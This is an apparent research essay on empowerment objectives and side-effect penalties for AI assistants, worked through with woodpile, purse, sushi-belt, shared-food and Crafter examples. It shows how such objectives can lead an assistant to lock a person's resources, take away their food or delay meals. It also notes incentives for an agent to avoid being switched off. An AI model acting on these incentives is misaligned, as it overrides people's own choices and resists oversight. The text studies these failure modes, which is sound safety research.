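Under the same logarithm, an extra log also adds more bits for a person who has few. If one log moves from a person with a hundred to a person with one, the first loses 0.04 bits and the second gains 1.32. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* similarly finds that a robot dividing a resource between two people will generally split it equally if each further unit adds no more power than the last. An assistant that cared about bits in this way would bring logs to the person who has fewest, but it would also be most reluctant to let that person burn them.

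### Locking the pile

So far the person has needed the assistant to light the fire. Now suppose they can burn logs unaided, and the assistant can only lock the pile for one turn. While it is locked, nobody can burn a log or build anything. The person can use one log per turn, and this evening they are about to burn one.

With 12 turns left before a fixed deadline, the assistant compares locking the pile with leaving it open. If it locks the pile, the person will have 10 logs and 11 turns, enough to reach all 286 sets of furniture. If it leaves the pile open, the person will have 9 logs and 11 turns, enough to reach 220 sets, so the assistant prefers to lock it.

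With 10 turns left, locking the pile and leaving it open are equally good. A locked pile leaves ten logs and an open one leaves nine, but the person has only nine turns to use them, so they can reach 220 sets either way. Under a fixed deadline, the assistant therefore has a reason to lock the pile for two turns and no preference after that. With a rolling horizon, the assistant always counts 12 turns ahead, so the tie never comes and locking always appears to save 66 sets.

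The figure of 286 is calculated on the assumption that after this turn the assistant will stand aside and let the person build whatever they like. On the next turn the assistant makes the same assumption and locks the pile again, so the person never gets the freedom that was used to justify each lock.

A measure that uses the assistant's real future behaviour gives a different result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, like Salge and Polani, treat the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions now and in later turns, as part of the world the person acts on. The next table applies this to the woodpile, looking 12 turns ahead, with an assistant that will keep the pile locked for some of those turns.

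| Turns locked out of the next 12 | Sets of furniture in reach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 286 | 8.16 bits |
| 3 | 220 | 7.78 bits |
| 6 | 84 | 6.39 bits |
| 9 | 20 | 4.32 bits |
| 11 | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| 12 | 1 | 0 bits |

If the assistant locks the pile every turn, the person still owns ten logs, but the only possible outcome is no furniture. Locking the pile for up to two turns doesn't lower the score, because ten open turns are enough to use ten logs, but no lock raises the score from this starting point either.

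Franzmeyer and colleagues made a third assumption about the assistant's future. When they counted the states the other agent could reach in their grid worlds, they assumed that the assistant would stay where it was for the whole look-ahead. If the assistant must keep a hand on the lid to hold the pile shut, this assumption treats one turn of holding as 12 and gives 0 bits, so the assistant lets go. If the lock springs open by itself after a turn, the same assumption gives the original 286, and the assistant locks again. The result can thus depend on whether the lock is programmed as something the assistant holds or something it sets.

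If an assistant could make a binding commitment not to intervene, the original forecast would be correct. Such commitments matter more for measures based on goals.

An assistant can also have a good reason to delay, since people make mistakes and a burnt log can't be recovered. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives an example in which a person wants a robot to do one of two things, and gives the wrong order or the wrong confirmation 10% of the time. The robot may require any number of confirmations before it acts, and starts again if the answers don't agree. Each step of waiting reduces the value of success by 1%. By the paper's formula, the person's goal-attainment capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot does best to ask for one confirmation and then obey, because a goal that it never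 lets the person attain adds nothing to their capability.

Under the same analysis, a robot that maximizes discounted channel capacity is expected to obey immediately. This is consistent with the woodpile example because either order given to the robot ends the game, so obeying uses up nothing the person might want later. At the woodpile, each fire burns a log that could have become a chair.

### Able to spend, and spending

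Using the assistant's real behaviour removes the case for a permanent lock on the pile, but not the bias against fires. Suppose the assistant locks the stove and leaves the pile open. The person can still make any of the 286 sets of furniture, so they score 8.16 bits. They would also start at 8.16 bits with the stove unlocked, so the measure doesn't initially distinguish between a person who may light a fire and one who may not.

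A difference appears once the person acts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores at a single state, but note that a deployed assistant would add up scores over all the states it visits, which can change which policy scores highest. Suppose the person wants a fire every evening and has no present use for furniture. If the stove is open, they burn a log each turn, and their scores at the start of ten successive turns add up to 57.2 bits. If it is locked, the pile stays full and the sum is 81.6 bits. The assistant therefore locks the stove, even though its calculation accurately predicts its own later actions.

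Recording fires as outcomes gives the open stove a higher running total, but only for the first seven turns. The person starts with 1,001 possible outcomes, or 9.97 bits, if the stove is open and 286 if it is locked. By the eighth turn they have burnt so many logs that the locked stove's total is higher, and after ten turns it is 81.6 bits, compared with 68.9 for the open stove. An assistant would therefore leave the stove open if it gave little weight to later turns, and lock it if it was patient.

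Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the conflict can be much worse than this. In their construction, a robot can let a person pursue any of four goals but freeze seven switches that are irrelevant to those goals, or it can let the person flip the switches but block every move towards a goal. Over three steps, empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, with the first option and 9 bits with the second. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore lets the person flip the switches, even though this leaves them unable to attain anything they want. Adding switches or steps can widen the gap without limit.

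Furniture plays the same role for someone who only wants to be warm. The measure rewards the assistant for keeping the person able to use logs in many ways. It gives no credit when the person uses one, which leaves them able to do less. Someone who values a friend's freedom usually also wants the friend to use it, at least on things the friend cares about. An assistant that maximizes potential empowerment can preserve a person's freedom with no regard for whether they use it, because the score doesn't depend on what the person will do.

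*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that chooses to have a child. They will have far fewer options for where to go on vacation, but an assistant should not get in their way. The robots in that work maximize effective empowerment instead. If a person at the woodpile burns a log every evening without fail, that choice transmits no information whether or not the pile is locked, so the assistant is indifferent to locking it. If the person instead tosses a coin each evening to choose between a fire and a chair, they can transmit 1 bit per turn when the pile is open and none when it is locked. This gives the assistant a reason to leave the pile open, but only because the person's behaviour varies. Effective empowerment still doesn't account for whether the person is cold.

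The paper also proves that, with a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward a roughly rational person gets. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that the person can reach any state given unlimited time. The woodpile fits neither assumption well. Someone who is cold is much more likely to want a fire than another stool, and once a log is burnt, the pile can't be full again unless somebody gathers a replacement. Because the result averages over goals, the assistant could also still fail the particular person who asked for a fire.

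A person can also lose control of the pile even when the logs do get used. Suppose the assistant takes over the carpentry and picks each piece of furniture at random. All 286 sets are still possible, but the person's actions don't affect which one gets made, so their empowerment is 0 bits. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that measures based only on whether states remain accessible can miss this kind of loss, because a state may stay accessible entirely through others' actions. They measure how much a person's own actions affect the future under the assistant's learned policy, and compare that with the same quantity under a reference assistant.

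They study bystanders, people who share a space with an assistant that serves someone else. Across the settings they tried, the bystander had less influence than under the reference assistant in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grid worlds. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same. At a shared woodpile, a neighbour's evening could depend on whose score the assistant maximizes and how, as well as on the number of logs.

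### What experiments have recorded

No one appears to have published an experiment like the woodpile example, in which an empowerment-maximizing assistant can build up a person's stock or keep them from using it, and the experimenters record how much the person consumes. The rankings above are therefore only calculations from the objective, and how a trained assistant would behave is still unknown.

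Many published set-ups lack one part of the woodpile example. In the grid world of Du and colleagues, the assistant moves heavy blocks out of a simulated person's way, and nothing gets used up. The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* takes nothing from a store the person owns. The agents that Ji and colleagues trained gather resources, but for themselves. A well-known grid world tests whether an agent interferes with a person's meal, but that agent has its own task and isn't maximizing the person's empowerment.

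Franzmeyer and colleagues came closest when they trained assistants to maximize another agent's choice, measured as the variety of states that agent would reach under its usual behavior. Three of their tests involve food.

In the first, a simulated "leader" wants an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. An assistant that looked only one step ahead, but gave high weight to later rewards, stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. One that looked 12 steps ahead with the same weighting stayed well clear. The researchers also tested an assistant that used Du and colleagues' method. It blocked the corridor when it looked 3 or 12 steps ahead and left it open when it looked one step ahead. The researchers suspected that their version of the method mixed the assistant's own options with the leader's. The assistants that blocked the corridor kept the leader from a meal because a dead end offers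 few moves, not because eating the apple reduced the leader's choice.

The second test is a foraging game in which the leader can eat an apple only when another agent stands on a different side of it. When the researchers rewarded the assistant for the variety of the leader's possible next moves, the leader got about as many apples as when they rewarded the assistant directly for apples. A leader whose partner doesn't cooperate spends much of its time waiting, with little choice of moves, so helping it eat also increases that variety. Nobody can store apples in this game, and the score covers only one step ahead, which is too short a horizon for saving to raise it.

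The third test is the most like the woodpile. Two consumers use three types of resource, and each dislikes one of them. At every step the assistant receives one unit of each type and gives it to either consumer or throws it away. Each consumer then tries to consume one of the two types it likes, picked at random, and the researchers count how often the unit is missing. With a random assistant, 33.6% of attempts failed, compared with 8.1% for an assistant trained directly to prevent failures and between 7.1% and 8.2% for different versions of an assistant trained to increase choice.

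The choice-trained assistants gave people what they wanted here without being told what that was. But a consumer can hold only one unit of each type, so there is no pile to build, and the assistant cannot stop anyone from consuming. The measure also favors consumption, because a consumer who holds both of the types it likes will end the step in one of two states, depending on which it consumes, and the assistant is rewarded for that variety. The equivalent at the woodpile would be a person who can keep only one log of each kind, receives new ones every morning, and chooses at random which to burn.

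## The sushi conveyor belt: eating treated as an irreversible change

The clearest published example of an agent keeping food from a person is Sushi, a grid world from *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). The paper studies side effects, which are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, moving one cell after each of the agent's actions, and the person eats the dish if it reaches the end. In the 2019 revision, the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there with or without taking the dish off the belt, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens to the dish.

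A penalty for side effects can give a robot a reason to stop someone from eating. Designers use such penalties because they can't list everything a robot should leave alone. If a robot has to carry a box across a room, for example, a general penalty for irreversible changes should keep it from breaking a vase on the way. But eating is also irreversible, so a robot penalized for every irreversible change, whoever causes it, does better if it takes the sushi away before the person can eat it.

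### Reachability and the penalties built on it

These penalties start from how easily an agent could get from one state to another. For two states x and y, let N be the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or 0.73, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, time doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get to y. In a deterministic world this is either 1 or 0.

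A side-effect penalty, d, compares the current state s with a baseline state s′. The agent then maximizes its task reward minus β × d, where β sets how much side effects count. The simplest version is the unreachability penalty:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′).

This penalty depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline, so it can't distinguish small damage from large. If a room has two vases, breaking one makes the baseline unreachable, so breaking the other adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that an agent would receive the same penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

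Relative reachability averages the loss over all states instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. A state adds to the penalty only if it is harder to reach now than from the baseline. The room with two vases has four states, since each vase is either whole or broken. With γ at 1, breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking the second raises the penalty to 3/4.

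Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related measure, attainable utility preservation. It penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, G, which may even be random. In its averaged form,

d(s; s′) = (1/|G|) Σ_g |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|,

where V_g(s) is the best score the agent could expect on goal g from state s. If each goal is to reach one particular state, V_g is the reachability of that state, and the remaining difference from relative reachability is the absolute value, which penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue its goals. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it.

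### Which state to compare with

Whether eaten sushi counts as a loss depends on the baseline. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state the world would be in if everything had happened as it did up to the previous step and the agent had then done nothing.

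When the person eats the dish, every state that contains a dish becomes unreachable. This raises the penalty if the baseline is the starting state, where the dish is uneaten. If the agent takes the dish off the belt first, many of those states stay reachable. With either inaction baseline, the person also eats the dish in the comparison world, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty.

### What the agents did

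Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents by tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state and updates it by trial and error. In the 2019 revision, they trained for 10,000 episodes with each of 20 random seeds. They then used a rating that was not given to the agents to score the resulting behavior from 0, for taking the dish, to 1, for going to the goal and leaving the dish alone.

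With the starting-state baseline, agents using the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 because they removed the sushi. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8, so penalties meant to make agents less disruptive had made them more likely to take a person's food. With either inaction baseline, the penalized agents came close to the best possible score.

Plain unreachability did not produce this result even with the starting-state baseline, but that was an accident. Because the belt moves after every action, the agent can never restore the starting state, in which the dish is at the beginning of the belt. The penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the agent's choices. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna called this an artifact of the grid world. Her group's 2018 version of the experiment supports this explanation, because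 there an agent could put an object back on the belt, and agents with nearly the same kind of penalty did remove the sushi.

Other experiments gave the same result as those with relative reachability. Turner and colleagues had a pallet move towards a person. The agent with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet, while agents with either inaction baseline let it pass. In the 2020 follow-up, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for their ability to carry out possible future tasks, with every state equally likely to be the goal. In a deterministic world, adding an inaction baseline to this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The agent interfered with the sushi an average of once per episode without the baseline and never with it. With rewards estimated by a small neural network rather than computed exactly, the averages were 0.64 and 0.05.

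The 2020 paper also proves how easily the incentive arises. The proof uses two abstract states, which here can stand for an uneaten dish and an eaten one. By default the person eats the dish at the next step, but the agent can prevent this for as long as it likes. Let F be the probability that a state will be the goal of the agent's next task. The agent gains by interfering whenever

F(uneaten) > (1 − γ) × F(eaten).

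While the dish is uneaten, the agent can still let the person eat it after a short delay. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can never get it back. With γ at 0.99, the agent therefore leaves the dish alone only if "eaten" is at least a hundred times as likely to be the next goal as "uneaten".

In these grid worlds, the penalty depends on what the agent itself could still bring about. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls such measures indexical. The agent takes the sushi to preserve its own options for the dish, and the person's options don't enter the calculation. The experiments therefore don't directly test an assistant scored on a person's empowerment. However, the loss has the same source in both cases, since a person who eats a meal also gives up everything else they could have done with it.

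### A meal as a share of the shelves

Relative reachability also applies to the purse. The person can reach 286 shelves with ten coins and 220 after one meal. With the ten-coin purse as the baseline, γ set to 1 and the average taken over those 286 shelves, losing 66 of them gives the meal a penalty of 66/286, or 0.23. The same meal lowers empowerment by 0.38 bits.

As the purse empties, the two measures move in opposite directions. The next table shows how much each further meal adds to the penalty, with the ten-coin purse still as the baseline.

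| Coins before the meal | Shelves lost | Added to the penalty | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 36 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.01 | 2.00 |

Relative reachability divides by the same number of states each time, so spending the first coin counts as the largest loss and spending the last counts as almost none. The logarithm reverses this order because it measures each loss relative to what the person has left. An assistant with a relative reachability penalty would object most strongly to the first meal bought from a full purse and barely object to a person spending their last coin.

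Discounting reduces the penalty. The 66 lost shelves all hold ten goods, so reaching any of them takes ten steps at one purchase per step. With γ at 0.9, each counts as 0.35 of a shelf, and the penalty for the first meal falls from 0.23 to 0.08.

### What the inaction baseline repairs

Suppose a person with ten coins will buy lunch unless the assistant stops them. A second person, also with ten coins, can't get to the shop and will have lunch only if the assistant fetches it. The table shows the penalty in each case, again with γ at 1. Attainable utility uses one goal for each of the 286 shelves.

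| What happens | Relative reachability, starting state | Relative reachability, inaction | Attainable utility, inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person buys lunch | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant stops them | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| The assistant fetches lunch for the second person | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| The assistant leaves the second person without lunch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inaction baseline exempts the lunch that the first person would have bought anyway, whether or not buying it is good. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explained in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the baseline is meant to show what happens by default, not what should happen, so that the agent isn't penalized for effects it didn't cause. If the first person were about to drop the coin down a drain instead, the baseline would exempt that too.

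Relative reachability with this baseline removes the incentive to stop the lunch, but it doesn't penalize an assistant that stops it. In the 2018 experiment, agents with this penalty pushed the sushi off the belt by accident in a small fraction of episodes, and then they had no reason to put it back. Attainable utility penalizes stopping the lunch, because the assistant leaves the person with more reachable shelves than they would have had by default.

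Neither measure exempts a meal that the assistant helps to provide. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to make an omelette. If the agent had done nothing, the eggs would still be whole, so breaking them counts as a loss under any of the three baselines. The task requires broken eggs, so the researchers rely on the task reward to make the agent break them despite the penalty. A large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, whereas the few steps an agent saves by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. The designer has to set β, the weight on the penalty, low enough for the agent to complete its task.

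By the same reasoning, an assistant will fetch lunch for the second person only if the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty of 0.23 × β. A specified task can provide that reward, but an assistant whose only aim is to preserve the person's options has nothing to offset the penalty. The repair therefore helps people who can feed themselves but not those who depend on the assistant for their meals.

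The inaction baseline can also delay a meal, because the agent is penalized at every step where its state falls short of the baseline. With β at 1, an assistant that fetches lunch in the first of 20 steps incurs a penalty of 0.23 at every step, or 4.6 in total. If it waits until the last step, it incurs the penalty only once. When the reward for lunch is the same at any time, the assistant therefore does best to wait until the end. Under the stepwise baseline, it incurs the 0.23 penalty once no matter when it fetches lunch, so it has no reason to wait.

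The stepwise baseline has a different weakness, which is that it treats the effects of the agent's earlier actions as the default. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Similarly, once the assistant has locked the woodpile, unburnt logs are the default. If it then unlocks the woodpile and the person lights a fire, the burnt log counts as a loss that the assistant caused.

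Because of the door example, the 2020 follow-up returned to comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, which brings back a problem called offsetting. If the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, it may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would otherwise have broken. Krakovna and colleagues proposed to prevent this by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage, and that it would give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

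### Why penalizing a drop in empowerment is not enough

Krakovna and colleagues also compared their penalty with empowerment, though they didn't test the comparison experimentally. They expected an agent that maximizes its empowerment to avoid breaking vases, because it could do less with a broken one. For the same reason, they expected it to try to prevent irreversible events it didn't cause, such as the person eating their meal. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described a person about to eat a sandwich. An agent rewarded only for reachable states has an incentive to take the sandwich away, so that "you preserve all the options related ..."

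An empowerment measure could also use an inaction baseline, penalizing the agent only if its empowerment fell below what it would have been by default. A meal that the person was going to eat anyway would then bring no penalty. But this measure would miss some kinds of damage, because new options can make up for lost ones in the total. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same.

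Such a hidden loss can be large. In the purse example, suppose the assistant arranges for the shop to sell pencils instead of books. A person with ten coins can still reach 286 shelves, so their empowerment hasn't changed. However, 220 of the original shelves had at least one book, and the person can no longer reach any of them. The 220 new shelves with pencils bring the total to 506, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 220/506, or about 0.43.

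Krakovna and colleagues also considered maximizing empowerment over only the states the agent could reach from the baseline. If a person with ten coins is going to buy lunch anyway, the measure would count only the 220 shelves they could reach afterwards, so an assistant would gain nothing by stopping the lunch. In a deterministic world, this would remove the incentive to interfere. The researchers saw no easy way to extend it to worlds with chance, where a state may be reachable only some of the time. It was also unclear to them how such a measure could penalize changes that an agent can reverse with some delay, since empowerment doesn't depend on how long each state takes to reach.

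According to Turner and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues discussed the opposite approach in 2016, minimizing an agent's own empowerment, because an agent with more control tends to have larger side effects. Turner and colleagues object that the result depends too much on how a programmer happens to encode the agent's actions.

### What later work on side effects changed

Researchers have since largely abandoned the starting-state baseline. Naiff and Goel dismiss it in their review because an agent that tries to hold the world in its initial state would interfere with everyone else in it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which is typical of more recent work, uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalizes only effects that the agent estimates to be negative. The agents that took the sushi therefore show how an early design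 behaved, and designers now know how to avoid that behavior.

Inaction baselines also have problems. Lindner and colleagues note that doing nothing isn't always safe, since an agent that stops steering a car on a highway will probably crash it. Similarly, a person who relies on an assistant for food goes hungry when it does nothing, but this counts as no effect under the baseline. Lindner and colleagues also show that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. In their example, an agent running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste.

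Krakovna came to doubt that a useful measure of side effects could leave out what people value. In the interview, she suggested building human preferences into the measure, for instance by giving some reachable states more weight than others. Then a shelf that nobody wants would add little to the penalty for eating a meal. She acknowledged the objection that if an agent has to learn people's preferences anyway, the measure may be no easier to build than one that learns their values directly.

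*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) treats the problem as a game between a person and an agent. The agent doesn't know its objective until the person reveals it, so it does best to prepare for a range of plausible objectives. This gives it a reason to save eggs, for example, but only until the person asks for an omelette.

Turner also reports that attainable utility preservation works in environments more complex than small grid worlds. These environments are based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. However, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes such measures as limited to relatively simple environments, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of the world.

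*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) also tested a simpler penalty, using language model agents that could do favors for one another, some of which risked harming an absent team. Penalizing harmful favors cut the rate of harm among risky favors from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favors (70.5%, down from 77.5%). The researchers then tried an automatic check that reported errors caused by the agents' earlier changes. Their results suggest that agents given this feedback can keep granting favors and choose safer ways to do so.

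## Agents that gather for themselves: a shared food supply and the game Crafter

In Sushi, reachable states mattered to the agent only through a penalty. In two other experiments, empowerment is an agent's only motive, and the agent needs the resources around it. In one, it starves if it goes two turns in a row without eating. In the other, it can make almost nothing until it has gathered wood. The agents in both experiments readily used up resources, but mainly when doing so kept them alive or opened further options.

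### Three agents and one stock of food

Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, simulated three identical agents that live off a shared stock of food. The stock holds at most 12 units and regrows by zero, one or two units per turn, depending on the run. The agents act in a fixed order. On its turn, an agent either idles or eats two units from the stock.

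An agent is satisfied, in need or dead. Eating leaves it satisfied. Idling, or trying to eat when fewer than two units of food are left, moves it from satisfied to in need or from in need to dead. All three agents start in need, so each must eat on its first turn and can then survive by eating every second turn. The researchers call this behavior parsimonious and eating on every turn greedy.

Each agent senses its own condition and the level of the stock, which gives 3 × 13 = 39 possible outcomes. It looks between one and ten of its own turns ahead, with a rolling horizon, and takes the action with the highest expected empowerment. To predict the stock, it starts out assuming that the other two agents eat on every turn in some runs, and with a probability of one half in others. When a prediction is wrong, the agent shifts the probabilities by 0.1.

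The researchers define scarcity as the share of greedy demand that the supply can't meet:

scarcity = 1 − (food supplied in eight rounds) / (food three greedy agents would eat in eight rounds).

Three greedy agents would eat 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 units. A full stock that regrows by one unit per turn supplies 12 + 24 = 36 units, so scarcity is 0.25. If a full stock doesn't regrow, scarcity is 0.75. If the stock regrows by two units per turn, scarcity is 0, even if the stock starts empty.

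### Eating as restored capacity

An agent that needs food dies if it idles, and a dead agent scores 0 bits. Eating therefore scores higher than idling whenever the agent could still affect something afterwards. The meal lowers the food stock but restores the agent's capacity to act.

A satisfied agent can safely skip a meal, so its choice is less obvious. A simplified version of the testbed, with one agent, no regrowth and a look-ahead of four turns, is small enough to work through by hand. The table shows the agent's empowerment after each action. Eating leaves the agent satisfied whatever its condition was before, so one column for eating covers both cases.

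| Meals in stock | After eating | After idling, if satisfied | After idling, if in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 1.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 0 bits |
| 3 | 2.32 bits | 2.58 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits | 0 bits |
| 5 | 3.00 bits | 2.81 bits | 0 bits |
| 6 | 3.00 bits | 2.81 bits | 0 bits |

With two or more meals in stock, an agent in need always eats. A satisfied agent eats if there are five or six meals and saves if there are three or fewer. Four turns leave time for only four meals, so eating the fifth removes no outcomes, just as the first meal from a full purse removed none over a short horizon. Eating also keeps the agent satisfied, which leaves it one more outcome than being in need would. When the stock is low, a satisfied agent loses more outcomes by eating than it preserves, so using food counts as a loss again.

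For these agents the bias against spending is mostly sensible, since an agent that saves when food is short lives longer. The scores make less sense when only one meal is left. A satisfied agent then scores 1 bit for idling and 0 for eating, but that bit comes from two possible outcomes, dying with the meal eaten and dying with it left over. An agent in need scores 0 either way, so its score gives it no reason to eat, although eating would let it live two turns longer.

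### When the agents ate and when they saved

In their first experiment, Guckelsberger and Polani calculated the empowerment of every state at three levels of scarcity and worked out what an agent would do. Its actions depended heavily on what it assumed about the other agents.

| Scarcity | Others assumed to eat every turn | Others assumed to eat half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Eats on every turn if it looks at least two turns ahead | Mostly eats, but is undecided when the stock is high |
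| 0.25 | Tries to keep the stock high and eats sparingly | Eats when the stock is high and saves when it is low |
| 0.75 | Saves in some states, but is often undecided, even between living and dying | Eats sparingly from the start if it looks more than three turns ahead |

The flow of food explains much of this pattern. At zero scarcity, six units grow back per round and two greedy neighbors eat four. If the agent also eats, the stock stays level, and if it idles, the stock rises by two. The agent doesn't expect to be able to lower the stock later, so idling makes the lower levels unreachable, and fewer outcomes remain as the stock nears its limit of 12. In this case empowerment favors eating because saving reduces the number of reachable outcomes.

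At a scarcity of 0.25, only three units grow back per round. With greedy neighbors, the stock falls by three if the agent eats and by one if it doesn't. Because the stock falls either way, the agent can reach low levels later but can't get back to high ones, so it saves. Neighbors who eat half the time take two units per round on average, so the stock falls by one if the agent eats and rises by one if it doesn't. The agent's empowerment is then highest at a middle stock level, and it eats above that level and saves below it. The researchers call this behavior mixed. With a longer look-ahead, the peak moves to a higher stock level and the agent starts saving earlier.

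At a scarcity of 0.75, food does not grow back. An agent that expects greedy neighbors and looks six turns ahead scores 0 bits in every state, because it foresees the same death whatever it does. If it looks only four turns ahead, it scores at most 1 bit. An agent that expects its neighbors to eat half the time scores 1.81 bits in its best state when it looks four turns ahead, and 0.64 bits when it looks six. Food therefore raises empowerment only while the agent's choices can change the future it foresees.

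The second experiment tested which assumption kept more agents alive. The researchers ran 21,600 simulations, with 50 runs for each combination of 27 levels of scarcity, eight look-aheads and the two assumptions. Survival after eight rounds hardly depended on the assumption. Survival dropped sharply at a scarcity of 0.47, where the stock starts with two units and regrows by one per turn. All three agents must eat in the first round, which takes six units, but at most five are available in that round.

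After four rounds at scarcities above 0.47, many more agents were still alive if they had assumed that the others ate half the time. At 0.75, all three agents were alive even with a look-ahead of one turn. The researchers concluded that a long look-ahead can do harm, because an agent that predicts certain death becomes undecided and sometimes stops eating.

None of these meals is consumption in the strict sense, because a satisfied agent gains only another turn of safety from eating, and the testbed has no food that an agent might want for its taste. A survival need can outweigh the loss of stock, as with the fire for someone who may freeze, but this doesn't change the calculation for a well-fed person with ten coins.

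### What crafting costs in Crafter

Hafner (2021) designed Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft, as a test for artificial agents and described it in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. The player explores a randomly generated map of 64 by 64 cells, collects resources, makes tools and fights off zombies and skeletons. Most of the resources are materials to build with. The player's food, water and rest levels fall over time, and it restores them by eating, drinking and sleeping. If any level reaches zero, the player begins to lose health, and it dies when its health runs out.

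The game records 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and eating a cow, and each adds roughly one point to the reward. In Hafner's tests, human experts earned an average reward of 14.3, and an agent that acted at random earned 2.1.

Tools use up materials, but they give access to others. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the game, lists the following costs.

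| Item | Materials used | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 2 wood | Making wood and stone tools nearby |
| Wood pickaxe | 1 wood | Mining stone and coal |
| Furnace | 1 stone | Making iron tools, together with a table |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 wood, 1 stone | Mining iron |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron | Mining diamonds |

The player can't pick the table up again or get the wood back. Like the knitting needles in the purse example, the table doesn't count as an item the player owns, but it lets the player make more kinds of items.

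Suppose a player has four pieces of wood and nothing to gather nearby. Its empowerment is measured one step ahead, with the contents of its inventory as the outcome. It can place a table, which leaves two pieces of wood, or keep all four, so it has two possible outcomes, or 1 bit. After placing the table, it can keep the two remaining pieces, make a pickaxe, make a sword or place a second table. These four outcomes give 2 bits, so using half the wood has raised its empowerment. A player who starts with only two pieces of wood has none left after placing the table, and its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0. As in the purse example, getting a tool raises empowerment only if enough materials remain to use it.

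### One policy to find options and another to use them

Ji and colleagues trained agents to maximize empowerment in Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of Crafter. The agent receives 1,345 numbers at each step and has 17 actions, which makes calculating empowerment exactly infeasible, so they estimated it with two policies that learn together.

The skill policy carries out skills, which are ways of behaving that respond to events along the way. A randomly drawn list of 16 numbers, z, labels each skill. A classifier looks at the state in which a skill began, s₀, and a later state, s₊, and estimates which skill the agent was carrying out. For each later state, the skill policy's score is essentially

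log₂ [ q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z) ],

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the skill and q is the probability the classifier gives it after seeing the two states. If the later state is no help, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. If it narrows the skill down to an eighth of the possibilities, the ratio is 8 and the score is 3 bits. The average score is never higher than the information that skills carry into the future, which in turn is never higher than the potential empowerment of s₀. It therefore gives a cautious estimate of how much an agent could do from that state.

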